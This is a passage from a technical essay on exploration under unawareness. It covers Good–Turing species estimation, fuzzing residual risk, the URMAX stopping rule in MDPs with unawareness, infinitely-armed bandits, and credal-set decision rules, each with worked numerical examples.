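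However, Awareness Reflection doesn't determine how far apart your possible future probabilities should be. If you expected your probability of sunshine to become either 0.41 or 0.39, you would stay at home either way, and the discovery would be worth nothing. If you expected it to become either 0.8 or 0, the discovery would be worth 1.5. Each of these forecasts has the right average, so you could satisfy the rule and still have no good estimate of what exploring is worth.

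Steele and Stefánsson extend the rule to preferences. If you predict that greater awareness alone would make you prefer home, you shouldn't prefer the beach now. Otherwise, you might pay to commit yourself to the beach to prevent yourself from acting on what you would later realise. You can still expect that a discovery might change your choice, as in the example, as long as you can't predict what you will finally choose.

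### A larger sense of ignorance

A discovery can also change how likely the agent thinks further discoveries are. Vierø reports that her later work with Karni allows for this, and that the probability an agent gives to becoming aware of something new measures its "sense of ignorance". In the wrapped book example, becoming aware of short stories lowers this probability if the probability of "something else" stays at 0.5, because short stories take some of that 0.5 and leave less for genres the recipient still hasn't thought of.

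With repeated trials, a surprise can also be evidence that surprises are common. Suppose an agent thinks a novel action produces surprises in either 10 percent or 1 percent of trials, and considers the two rates equally likely, so its overall chance of a surprise is 5.5 percent. After one surprise, it becomes much more confident in the higher rate, and the chance of another surprise rises to 9.2 percent. Reverse Bayesianism permits this because it fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, not their total.

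In this case, the discovery strengthens the argument for exploring further. Suppose the familiar action is still worth 10 and the novel one has an ordinary value of 8. By the one-period formula in the previous section, the value of surprise had to exceed about 44 to justify the first trial, but only about 30 to justify another after a surprise. If the first trial had brought no surprise, the threshold would have risen to about 46.

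The argument doesn't get stronger if the agent becomes equally unsure about all its actions. Vierø gives the example of COVID-19, a discovery that came from familiar actions and led people to expect that such actions could have other unforeseen consequences.

If the agent expects surprises to be bad, a larger sense of ignorance makes it more cautious. Suppose the policymaker sets g at −50. With a probability of 0.1 for the catch-all, the expected gain from solar radiation management is 6.6 − 5 = 1.6, so she should go ahead. A small trial then reveals a harmless side effect that nobody had predicted, which leads her to raise the probability of the catch-all to 0.2. If she scales down the listed events in proportion and the side effect does not change their values, the expected gain falls to about −4.1, so she should now refrain.

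## Estimating the chance of discovery from past discoveries

The policymaker in the last example raised her probability for the catch-all from 0.1 to 0.2, but neither number came from the model. An agent with a long record of exploring can instead estimate the discovery probability, ξ, by counting how often its past observations were new, without having to describe what it will find next.

### Counting the kinds seen once

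Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while working on German ciphers. Ecologists have since used it widely.

Suppose an ecologist traps 100 insects and sorts them into 23 species. Four species are common, with 25, 20, 15 and 12 insects each. Two species appear three times, five appear twice and 12 appear once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species as the share of trapped insects whose species appears exactly once, which is 12/100 = 0.12.

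To see why this works, suppose she sets aside one of the 100 insects at random and checks whether its species appears among the other 99. The species is missing only if the insect is one of the 12 singletons, so the chance that it is missing is 0.12. The next insect she catches will be compared with 100 insects instead of 99, so its chance of belonging to a new species is about the same.

The algebra is just as short. Let pⱼ be the chance that any one observation is of kind j. The agent misses kind j in n independent observations and then meets it in the next one with probability pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, so

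expected chance of novelty after n observations = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

The second line is the expected chance of novelty after n − 1 observations instead of n, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n. The argument holds whatever the kinds are, however many there are and however common each one is.

A single estimate can still be far off. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of novelty is no further above the estimate than

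(1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ) / n)

and no further below it than the same amount plus 1/n. With 100 observations and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.51. The ecologist can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of a new species is below about 0.63. A margin of 0.05 would take about 10,000 observations. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, and Bubeck and colleagues suspect from their simulations that the estimate is more accurate than this when little remains to be found. But an agent that wants a guarantee from a short record won't get a useful one. In the earlier choice between 10 and 8, v\* has to exceed about 25 if ξ is 0.12 and only about 11 if ξ is 0.63, and if ξ is 0 no value of surprise is high enough.

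### Forecasting the next sample

Before paying for another 100 traps, the ecologist may want to know how many new species they would catch. Good and Toulmin answered this in 1956. Suppose a species turns up x times on average in a sample of the original size, with the number of appearances following a Poisson distribution, and the further sample is λ times as large. The chance that the species is absent from the first sample and present in the second is

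e⁻ˣ(1 − e^(−λx)) = λ · xe⁻ˣ − λ² · x²e⁻ˣ/2 + λ³ · x³e⁻ˣ/6 − …

In this series, xe⁻ˣ is the chance that the species appears exactly once in the first sample, x²e⁻ˣ/2 is the chance that it appears exactly twice, and so on. Adding up over all species and replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives the forecast

new kinds = λm₁ − λ²m₂ + λ³m₃ − …

where m₁ is the number of kinds seen once, m₂ the number seen twice, and so on. For another 100 insects, λ is 1 and the forecast is 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new species. (The four common species contribute +1, −1, +1 and −1, which cancel.) This is fewer than the 12 that a constant chance of 0.12 would produce, because each discovery leaves less to discover.

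When the further sample is no larger than the first, this forecast is hard to improve on without assumptions about the population. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that the forecast's worst-case error is at most 1 + λ times, and so at most twice, the lowest that any method can guarantee.

Beyond that size, the powers of λ grow and the forecast becomes unreliable. For another 200 insects, the rare species contribute 24 − 20 + 16 = 20. But the two most common species, with 25 and 20 insects, contribute 2²⁵ − 2²⁰, which brings the forecast to more than 32 million new species. If they had 26 and 19 insects instead, the forecast would be about minus 67 million. The formula is still right on average, as *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) notes, but its variance grows without limit.

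Stopping the series after a fixed number of terms doesn't solve this, according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted proposed a more gradual cutoff in 1976. In the modern version, the statistician averages the results of stopping the series at random points, which gives the later terms very little weight. With one of the settings that *More for less* (2019) lists for predicting new genetic variants, the stopping point never comes after the fourth term, and the forecast for 200 more insects is about 13 new species.

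*Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) reports that, without further assumptions, no method, including smoothing, can forecast reliably beyond a further sample of roughly log n times the original, where n is the number of observations in the original sample. If an agent's record grows from 100 observations to a million, the agent can forecast only about three times as far ahead, relative to the size of its record.

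### Adding a prior

An agent that is willing to assume something about the rare kinds can forecast further. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, review the most common way to do this, which uses the Pitman–Yor process. This is a prior over all the ways that probability could be divided among an unlimited number of kinds. It has two parameters, α (at least 0 and below 1) and θ (above −α). After n observations of k kinds, the chance that the next observation is new is

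(θ + kα) / (θ + n)

A larger α means that more of the probability belongs to very rare kinds. When α is above 0, the number of kinds found grows in proportion to n^α in the long run, so at α = 0.5 an agent needs four times as much data to find twice as many kinds.

With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the ecologist's chance of a new species is 12.5/101, or about 0.124, close to the Good–Turing figure. The model also gives a probability distribution for this chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. That is far more precise than the margin of 0.51, but the extra precision comes from the prior. With the same θ and insects, the chance would be about 0.01 if α were 0 and 0.19 if α were 0.8.

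| Further insects | Good–Toulmin forecast | Smoothed forecast | Pitman–Yor forecast (α = 0.5, θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 200 | 32.5 million | 13 | 18 |

The prior also avoids some odd results of the general Good–Turing rule, which estimates the total probability of the kinds seen r times as (r + 1) times the number of kinds seen r + 1 times, divided by n. The ecologist saw no species exactly four times, so the rule gives zero probability to the two species she saw three times. The Pitman–Yor model gives them about 0.05. Balocchi and colleagues explain that, in large samples, the model amounts to a smoothed Good–Turing estimate in which αk replaces the number of kinds seen once. Here αk is 11.5, and she saw 12 species once.

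In this model, each discovery is also evidence that more remains to be discovered, an effect Vierø calls a larger sense of ignorance. If the next insect is a new species, the chance that the one after it is new is 13/102, or about 0.127. If the next insect is a familiar species, that chance is 12.5/102, or about 0.123. When α is 0, the number of past discoveries doesn't affect the chance.

The agent can learn α from its data if the model is correct, but it can't learn θ in the same way. Balocchi and colleagues prove that conclusions about θ depend on the agent's prior for it, however large the sample. This matters most for short records. Changing θ from 1 to 10 would raise the ecologist's chance of a new species from 0.124 to 0.195.

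### Choosing where to look

An agent with several places to explore can compare their estimated chances of novelty. It shouldn't simply choose the highest estimate, though, because an unlucky start could make it neglect a good source. Bubeck and colleagues handle this with a rule called Good-UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. Their motivation was the security of power grids. An operator may have more than 100,000 possible faults to consider and only minutes to simulate them, and several methods for suggesting which faults to simulate next. Good-UCB chooses the source i with the highest value of

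(interesting items seen exactly once) / nᵢ + C · √(ln(4t) / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of requests to source i so far, t is the current round and C sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. For the grid operator, an interesting item is a dangerous fault.

Suppose source A has produced 12 such items in 100 requests and source B has produced one in 20. With C = 0.5, A scores 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 and B scores 0.05 + 0.28 = 0.33, so the operator should try B next, even though its estimate is lower. If B's count of items seen once stays at one, the operator will return to A after about 14 more requests, because B's bonus will have shrunk.

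Bubeck and colleagues compare this rule with an ideal searcher that always knows which source has the highest chance of yielding something new. If no interesting item can come from two sources, the rule's expected shortfall after t requests to K sources is at most of the order of √(Kt ln t). With their constants and seven sources, this bound exceeds the total number of requests until t is about 40,000, so it guarantees nothing before then. They point out that the bound also doesn't account for an agent's ability to catch up after neglecting a rich source, since the items there remain undiscovered.

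A second result is that Good-UCB takes the shortest possible time to reduce the chance of novelty at every source to a given target, in a limiting case with very many equally likely items at each source. The first simulation has seven sources, and the share of interesting items halves from one source to the next, from 51.2 percent to 0.8 percent. With these sources in the limiting case, rotating through them in turn takes more than four times as long as Good-UCB to reduce the chance of novelty at every source to 12.8 percent, and twice as long to reduce it to 0.8 percent.

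In the simulations, Good-UCB clearly beat rotation even with only 128 items per source, and came close to the ideal searcher with 10,000. It also did better in a test that broke all the assumptions, where five overlapping sources produced random whole numbers and the interesting ones were primes. But these runs used values of C between 0.02 and 0.5, while the proof of the shortfall bound requires a C of about 4.2, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version of the rule that performed well.

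The assumption that sources don't overlap also affects which search strategy is best. Suppose an agent has two requests and three sources. The first source always yields item 1. The second yields item 1 or item 2, each with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing of interest. The third does the same with items 1 and 3. A searcher that always picks the source most likely to yield a new item starts with the first source and finds 1.4 items on average. One that uses the second and third sources finds 1.44 on average, because either may also yield item 1.

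### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers face the ecologist's problem on a much larger scale. A fuzzer is a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software to find faults. If it runs for a week and finds none, its user can't conclude that the software is safe. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a trapped animal and the software's response, such as the path taken through the code, as the animal's species. If a billion inputs have produced ten paths that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input reveals a new path is about one in 100 million.

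Böhme uses this figure as a measure of residual risk. If the tester's tools would recognise a vulnerability and count it as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes a first vulnerability can't be higher than the chance that it reveals anything new. The tester can also estimate how much longer the fuzzer would have to run to bring that chance below a level the client accepts. Such estimates could help divide effort between projects. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. It gave each project roughly the same time, although some campaigns stopped making progress within hours while others kept finding things for days.

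To test the approach, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. He reports reasonably low bias and high precision for his estimates of the discovery probability, the share of species already found and the number of species that further testing would find. The errors shrank as the number of inputs grew, and estimates from one campaign were fairly representative of others of the same length. This is encouraging because AFL's past discoveries affect the inputs it tries next, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. Böhme calls the study preliminary and lists correcting for the bias this causes as future work.

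An estimate of the total number of species is harder to check than an estimate of the chance that the next input will find a new one. A tester can check the second by running the fuzzer for longer and counting the new paths, but nobody can determine exactly how much of a real program is reachable by analyzing its code. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) therefore treats the reliability of estimated totals as an open question.

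The risk estimate also applies only to inputs like those the fuzzer generates. An attacker who studies the code and builds an input by hand is sampling from a different source, so the attacker's chance could be very different from the fuzzer's one in 100 million.

### Why past surprises are a reason to expect more

The ecologist and the tester count discoveries of a familiar kind. An agent that occasionally meets something outside its model has no such clear record, but Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* that its past surprises give it reason to expect more.

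They first show why deduction can't provide that reason. In their model, an agent can reason only with sentences about possibilities it is aware of. To decide whether it is unaware of something, it goes through every sentence in its language, finds that it is aware of all of them and concludes that its list of possibilities is complete. It concludes this even after many discoveries have shown that earlier lists were incomplete.

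Induction leads to a different conclusion. Grant and Quiggin count a claim as supported by historical induction if the agent believes that it was true at some time in the past and doesn't believe that it was ever false. An agent that has made a discovery knows that it was once unaware of something, but it can never establish that it was ever aware of everything. So the claim "there is something I am unaware of" has inductive support. An agent that can see that everyone else has overlooked something also has reason to think that it has done the same.

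By this standard, one discovery long ago is enough to show that the agent should expect its list to be incomplete. No run of uneventful years could count against that claim, because going without discoveries doesn't prove that none remained. But the agent doesn't learn whether ξ is 0.5 or one in a billion. The Good–Turing estimate gives a number, which falls after a long run of familiar observations, but the agent can use it only if it can treat its observations as repeated draws from one source.

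Grant and Quiggin also recognise that experience can support the opposite conclusion. A builder who has always noticed problems at least a week before they arose can reasonably treat a job that finishes this Friday as free of surprises. They call this the small world principle, which allows the agent to act as if its list were complete when a problem is below some level of complexity. They accept that this won't prevent every surprise, and the agent has to choose the level from its experience with similar problems.

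### Where the count misleads

All the estimates assume that future observations will come from the same source as past ones. The Good–Turing estimate depends only on totals, so it can't show whether the source has changed. If all 12 of the ecologist's singletons were among her last 20 insects, perhaps because the season had changed, her recent rate of discovery would be at least 0.6, but the estimate would still be 0.12.

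The problem is worse for an action the agent has never taken. The tribe has performed the ritual thousands of times and seen the sun rise every time, so its Good–Turing estimate of the chance of novelty on mornings with the ritual is zero. It has no estimate for mornings without the ritual, because n is zero. Good-UCB avoids this by trying every source once before comparing any, so the agent has to begin exploring before it has a reason based on counts.

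The agent must also recognise a new kind of outcome when one occurs. In an earlier paper by Grant and Quiggin, *Learning and Discovery* (2006), a physicist fires electrons at a metal sheet and expects them either to pass through or to be absorbed. He has not considered that the sheet might emit gamma rays. If his detector can't register them, he may record the result as absorption, and his count of new kinds will stay at zero however often the sheet emits gamma rays. Errors can also inflate the count. If two of the ecologist's specimens were damaged members of common species that she mistook for new ones, they would account for 0.02 of her 0.12 estimate.

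Even without errors, the estimate depends on how finely the agent sorts its observations. If the ecologist treated every insect as a separate kind, she would have 100 singletons and an estimate of 1. If she sorted them only into beetles and flies, and had many of each, the estimate would be 0. Not every new kind counts towards ξ, which covers only what none of the agent's current models can explain. An ecologist's models can explain a new species of beetle, for example. If she would classify anything they can't explain as a new kind, then 0.12 estimates an upper bound on ξ, and the true value may be far lower.

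Finally, a count of new kinds doesn't measure their value. Suppose one source has a 0.12 chance of a new kind worth 1, and another has a 0.01 chance of a new kind worth 100. An agent that maximises the count would choose the first, although the expected gain is 0.12 from the first and 1 from the second. Good-UCB reduces this problem by counting only interesting items. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes a similar approach in software testing, where one method considers only code that might be vulnerable when determining when to stop. Both require someone to specify in advance what makes a discovery matter. The grid operator can do this because a simulation shows whether a fault is dangerous, and finding a dangerous fault in a simulation harms nobody. An agent that explores by acting in the world may not know whether a new kind is good or bad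 until it has suffered the consequences.

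## How long to search for undiscovered actions

An agent can be unaware of its own options as well as of their outcomes. The owner of the wild site couldn't consider farming the plant elsewhere until a botanist thought of it. An agent that suspects it is missing such an action can search for one, but the search takes time, and repeated failure could mean either that there is nothing to find or that the agent hasn't searched for long enough.

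### A process with an explore action

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the agent is in one of finitely many states and takes an action, which earns a reward and may move the agent to another state. The chance of each move depends only on the current state and action. An agent that knows all its actions can learn their effects by trying each one many times.

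Halpern, Rong and Saxena add actions that the agent doesn't know about, and a special explore action that may reveal them. For example, a new video game player may not suspect that the game responds to eye movements. In chess, exploring means thinking about the position, and in a video game it might mean trying keys at random. The discovery function D(j, t) is the probability that the agent's t-th attempt reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered in the current state and all earlier attempts have failed.

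How D changes with t depends on the search. When someone looks for the power button on a new phone, D rises because each failure leaves less surface to check. If the agent tests possible actions at random, D is constant. They expect D to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, because she comes to suspect that no proof exists. That reason doesn't quite work, since D already assumes that there is something to find. But D can still fall because she learns that the search is difficult. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, and she initially considers all values of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After t − 1 failures, her probability of success on the next attempt is 1/(t + 1).

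### When no rule is good enough

Suppose an agent has a familiar action that pays 10 per period. It knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action pays 20, but it doesn't know what the action is. Let D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

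(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · … · (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

Each factor 1 − 1/(t + 1)² equals t/(t + 1) times (t + 2)/(t + 1), so most terms cancel in the product. The chance of failure is about 0.545 after ten attempts and 0.505 after a hundred, and it always stays above one half. The agent's expected long-run payoff per period can't exceed 15 however long it searches, although the best action yields 20.

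Halpern, Rong and Saxena prove that no rule can guarantee a near-optimal result if the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed. If the sum is infinite, a rule with this guarantee exists.

For the finite case, let c be a number below 1 that D(1, t) never exceeds. Then 1 − D is at least (1 − c)^(D/c), because the straight line 1 − x lies above the curve (1 − c)^(x/c) between the two points where they meet, x = 0 and x = c. Multiplying over all attempts gives

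chance of never succeeding ≥ (1 − c)^(sum of D / c)

This bound is above zero if the sum is finite. In the example, c is 1/4 and the sum is about 0.645, so the bound is about 0.476, slightly below the true limit of 0.5.

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − D, which is at most e^(−D), so the chance that every attempt fails is at most e^(−sum of D). With infinitely many attempts, this chance falls to zero if the sum grows without limit.

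The theorem uses D(1, t), the case with one action left to find, because Halpern, Rong and Saxena assume that having more undiscovered actions never makes a discovery less likely. For the impossibility proof, they construct an environment where the only action missing from a certain state is the best one. The agent can't rule out this environment even if it knows how many states and actions there are and what the highest reward is. (If there is only one state and the agent knows that j actions are missing, the proof uses D(j, t) instead.)

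Searching can be worthwhile even when the sum is finite. If the agent in the example has 1,000 periods and earns nothing while it explores, it should make up to 30 attempts, because each has a high enough chance of doubling its payoff for the remaining periods. But if those attempts all fail, the agent has learned little about whether a better action exists. If it started with a probability of one half that one exists, no number of failures could bring that probability below one third, whereas with a constant D of 0.02, 220 failures would bring it down to about 1 percent.

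### The stopping number in URMAX

When the sum is infinite, the agent can use the URMAX algorithm, which extends Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz's RMAX. Until an agent using RMAX has tried an action often enough in a given state to estimate its effects, it plans as if the action led to a state that yields the highest possible reward forever. This gives the agent a reason to try every action it knows about.

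URMAX gives the explore action a limit of its own, K₀ attempts in each state. After that, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent stops. The stopping number K₀ is the smallest M for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, M) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

where N is the number of states and δ is the chance of failure that the agent will accept overall. By the second inequality, if a state has an undiscovered action, the chance that K₀ attempts all miss it is at most δ/(4N). Over N states this adds up to at most δ/4, and the rest of δ allows for errors in estimating what the actions do. The guarantee covers one discovery per state. For the same confidence that no further action is missing, the agent would have to start counting again after each discovery.

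With a single state, the stopping numbers are as follows.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Attempts needed if δ = 0.05 | Attempts needed if δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 220 | 415 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 121 | About 6,100 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | No number is enough | No number is enough |

At δ = 0.05, the agent with the falling chance can stop sooner than the agent with the constant chance, because its chance starts at one half and stays above 0.02 for the first 48 attempts. At δ = 0.001, it needs almost 15 times as many attempts as the agent with the constant chance. To halve the probability of missing the action, an agent with a constant D of 0.02 needs about 34 more attempts, however many it has already made, while an agent with D = 1/(t + 1) has to double its total.

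A sum can also be infinite but grow so slowly that searching is impractical. If D falls like 1/(t ln t), the agent has to square its number of attempts to halve the chance of missing the action, for example from a thousand to a million. Halpern, Rong and Saxena show that the time needed is then exponential in 1/δ, whereas with D = 1/(t + 1) it is polynomial. They also prove that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better than URMAX. If the required time is exponential, they recommend that engineers program the actions into a robot instead of leaving it to discover them.

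Polynomial time can also be too long. Humanoid robots can have more than 20 degrees of freedom, which are roughly the independent ways a robot can move. If a robot had 20, each with only ten settings, and a single combination was useful, random testing would have a constant D of 10⁻²⁰. The sum of D over all tests would be infinite, but the stopping number at δ = 0.05 would be about 4 × 10²⁰. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the same model to cases like this, where there are very many possible actions and only a few are useful.

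The agent doesn't need to know the number of actions, the highest reward or N, because URMAX can start with low guesses and raise them in every round. Between rounds, the agent follows its best policy so far for long enough that the next round of learning hardly lowers its average reward. Each round includes new attempts to explore, so this version of the agent never permanently stops searching.

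An agent can do without knowing the number of actions only on the assumption that having more undiscovered actions doesn't make discovery harder. Halpern, Rong and Saxena show what can happen without this assumption. Suppose D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), and the actions have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent that knows there are at most ten undiscovered actions has at most a 5 percent chance of finding none in 190 attempts, if any exist. An agent that doesn't know the number can never be confident that none remain. After t failures, there might still be 9t actions to find, since the chance of finding none of them in t attempts would be 90 percent. The best one might have more than ten times the agent's current reward.

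The agent does need to know D, which Halpern, Rong and Saxena treat as its subjective probability and give to the algorithm as an input. Past discoveries can help the agent estimate D for the next few attempts, but whether the sum is finite depends on all the attempts it hasn't made yet. For example, D might equal 1/(t + 1)² for the first million attempts and then stay constant. The sum would be infinite, but the agent couldn't use the first million attempts to distinguish this search from the hopeless one, where D equals 1/(t + 1)² forever.

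### An unlimited supply of similar options

In some searches, it is easy to find another option but hard to find a good one. A company can always drill somewhere else for oil, and a job seeker can usually apply to another employer. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) models this as a choice among an unlimited number of slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and has its own fixed chance of success. In the paper's main case, that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent has n rounds and wants as few failures as possible.

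The number of arms it should try comes from a simple trade-off. Suppose it tries C arms. A new arm fails half the time on average, so trying them all costs about C/2 failures. The best of the C arms still fails with an average probability of 1/(C + 1), so using it for the remaining rounds costs about n/C more. The total

C/2 + n/C

is smallest when C = √(2n), and it then also equals √(2n). With 10,000 rounds, the agent would try about 141 arms and fail about 141 times, or 1.4 percent of the time.

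This calculation assumes that the agent can identify the best arm after trying each one once, so it gives a lower limit on failures. Berry and colleagues also describe a rule that an agent could follow in practice. The agent plays each arm until that arm fails, then moves to a new one. If an arm succeeds √n times in a row, the agent keeps it for good. If the agent reaches its √n-th arm without such a run, it goes back to the arm with the best record. The expected number of failures is at most 2√n, which is 200 in 10,000 rounds. An agent that switched arms after every failure and never settled on one would fail about 11 percent of the time.

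The figure of √n depends on the distribution of the arms' average payoffs. Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, use a number β to describe how rare good arms are. The chance that a new arm's average payoff is within ε of the best possible is roughly proportional to ε^β for small ε, so a higher β means that near-best arms are rarer. If the best possible average is 1 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number of arms to try is on the order of n^(β/(1 + β)). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this is 10 arms if β is 1/3, 100 if β is 1 (as with the uniform distribution) and 1,000 if β is 3.

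Wang and colleagues point out that without any assumption about new arms, finding a near-best one can be arbitrarily hard. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) emphasises that the shape of the distribution from which arms are drawn determines the best achievable rate, and *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) still assumes such a distribution.

An agent can achieve the best possible long-run success rate without knowing the distribution. Berry and colleagues cite a 1995 rule by Herschkorn, Peköz and Ross that does this for every distribution. It abandons the first arm after one failure, the second after two failures in a row, the third after three in a row, and so on. But it spends a long time on mediocre arms. With uniformly distributed arms and 500 rounds, it succeeds 79 percent of the time, while rules that use the distribution reach up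 to 92 percent.

An agent that knows little about the distribution could also settle for an arm close to the top fraction of all arms, as *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) proposes. For example, 299 randomly chosen arms have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the top 1 percent, whatever the distribution. But the agent can't tell how much better the untried arms might be, so it can't decide whether 299 is too many or too few.

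This uncertainty doesn't go away as the search continues. If no two arms are equally good, the chance that the next arm is better than all t arms so far is 1/(t + 1). The sum of these chances is infinite, so an agent that searched forever would keep finding better arms. The distribution determines whether the improvements are worth the failures.

Berry and colleagues leave open the case where the distribution is unknown and each arm is also evidence about the others, which they describe as interesting and difficult. They also warn that real options may not be interchangeable draws, although their model assumes they are. For example, molecules that a company might test as drugs aren't independent of each other. The agent in this model is uncertain only about how good an option is. It already knows that every new arm will give a reward of 1 or 0, so it is never unaware of a possible outcome.

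### Arriving in a state outside the model

An agent may also know all its actions but find that one of them leads to a state it had never represented. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their example is a spacecraft that leaves its home planet after exploring it. The agent learns over T episodes of H steps each, and every episode starts in the same familiar state. The agent keeps an estimate of the total reward it could still earn from each state it knows, so it has no estimate for a state it didn't know existed.

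Zhu and colleagues give the new state the average of the known states' estimated values. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each worth at most 1, and the agent knows three states, which it values at 6, 9 and 12. A new state starts at 9. It then joins the model permanently, and the agent learns about it as it does about any other.

The estimates that guide the agent's choices are meant to be optimistic, as in RMAX. They should be at least as high as the true values, so that the agent doesn't dismiss a good option before trying it. An average can serve as an optimistic estimate only if new states aren't too good. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state, which they call the homeland condition. They also show that any fixed fraction of the average, such as 90 percent, can be too low. For example, if every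 action always gives a reward of 1, all states are equally valuable, so any estimate below the average is too low.

The homeland condition largely excludes the discoveries that would make exploration most worthwhile. If the new state in the example were worth 15, the agent would start with an estimate of 9 and could never raise it, because the algorithm only lowers its optimistic estimates. The agent might then avoid the best state it had found.

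The time discovery takes depends on a second assumption, that from any state, every action has at least a small chance of leading to every other state. With 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and δ = 0.05, this chance must be at least about 0.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with high probability, discover every state within √T episodes, or 100 here. Their proof bounds the chance of missing a given state at δ/3, or about 1.7 percent. With 100 hidden states, all as hard to reach as the assumption allows, the agent would therefore still miss one or two on average. A slightly higher minimum chance would fix this.

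But the assumption also means the agent doesn't need to look for new states, because it will reach them whatever it does. The tribe with the sunrise ritual would have to skip the ritual deliberately to reach a new one.

Zhu and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. If S is the number of states and A the number of actions, the regret is at most of the order of

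√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first two terms are the same as for the algorithm they build on, which knows every state from the start. The third is the price of unawareness. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

Zhu and colleagues describe the bound as comparable to the best results for agents that know all their states, but this holds only when there are very many actions. The third term is √(HS/A) times the first. With 20 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, it is 20 times as large. For the same number of steps and states, the two terms would be equal only if the agent had 2,000 actions. In most ordinary problems, unawareness would therefore account for most of the bound, although the agent's actual losses could be much lower.

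### What the agent has to know first

All three models require the agent to know something about what it hasn't found. URMAX needs a discovery function, and the bandit rules need a distribution of options to set an efficient search length. Zhu and colleagues' agent needs a range of rewards, because its estimates start at the highest possible total and the homeland condition limits how good a new state can be.

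Some mistakes about these inputs are easier to notice than others. Suppose a bandit agent with 10,000 rounds assumes β is 1 when it is 3. It tries 100 arms and expects the best one to fail about 1 percent of the time, but that arm will fail about 19 percent of the time on average. The agent can notice the difference and try more arms.

An agent that uses URMAX gets no such warning. If it assumes that D is 0.02 when it is really 0.002, it will stop after 220 attempts with a 64 percent chance of having missed an action that exists. Its record will look the same as if there had been nothing to find. If the agent can narrow D only to between 0.002 and 0.02, its stopping number at δ = 0.05 could be anything from 220 to 2,192.

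## Exploring with a range of probabilities

An agent that can only narrow a probability to between 0.002 and 0.02 could calculate with a single figure in that range. Some decision theorists think it should keep the whole range instead, because its evidence doesn't support any single figure. The set of probability distributions it keeps is called its credal set. When new evidence arrives, the agent conditions each distribution in the set separately. A credal set doesn't add any outcomes to the model, but it can lead the agent to explore when it otherwise wouldn't, or not to explore when it otherwise would.

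### Two rules for choosing

With a credal set, each action has a range of expected utilities. Suppose again that the familiar action yields a utility of 10, and that the novel one yields 20 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise yields 0. The novel action's expected utility is then between 4 and 12.

Under the maxmin rule, an agent judges each action by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. A maxmin agent takes the familiar action here, because its lowest expected utility is 10, compared with 4 for exploring.

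Maximality rejects an action only if some other action has a higher expected utility under every distribution. The familiar action is better if the chance of 20 is below one half, and the novel action is better if it is above, so the agent may take either, regardless of what it was doing before.

Both rules can require an agent to pay for information. If the chance is p, learning the payoff before choosing is worth 10 + 10p, which is at least 12. A maxmin agent will therefore pay up to 2, and maximality also requires the agent to learn first at any price below 2. At prices from 2 to 6, maximality permits learning but doesn't require it, even though the information is worth no more than 5 at any chance in the range. At a price of 5.5, for example, learning first is never the best option, but maximality permits it because neither alternative is better across the whole range. Learning first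 beats the familiar action when the chance is high and the novel action when the chance is low. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule permits only actions that are best under at least one distribution, so it permits learning only at prices up to 5.

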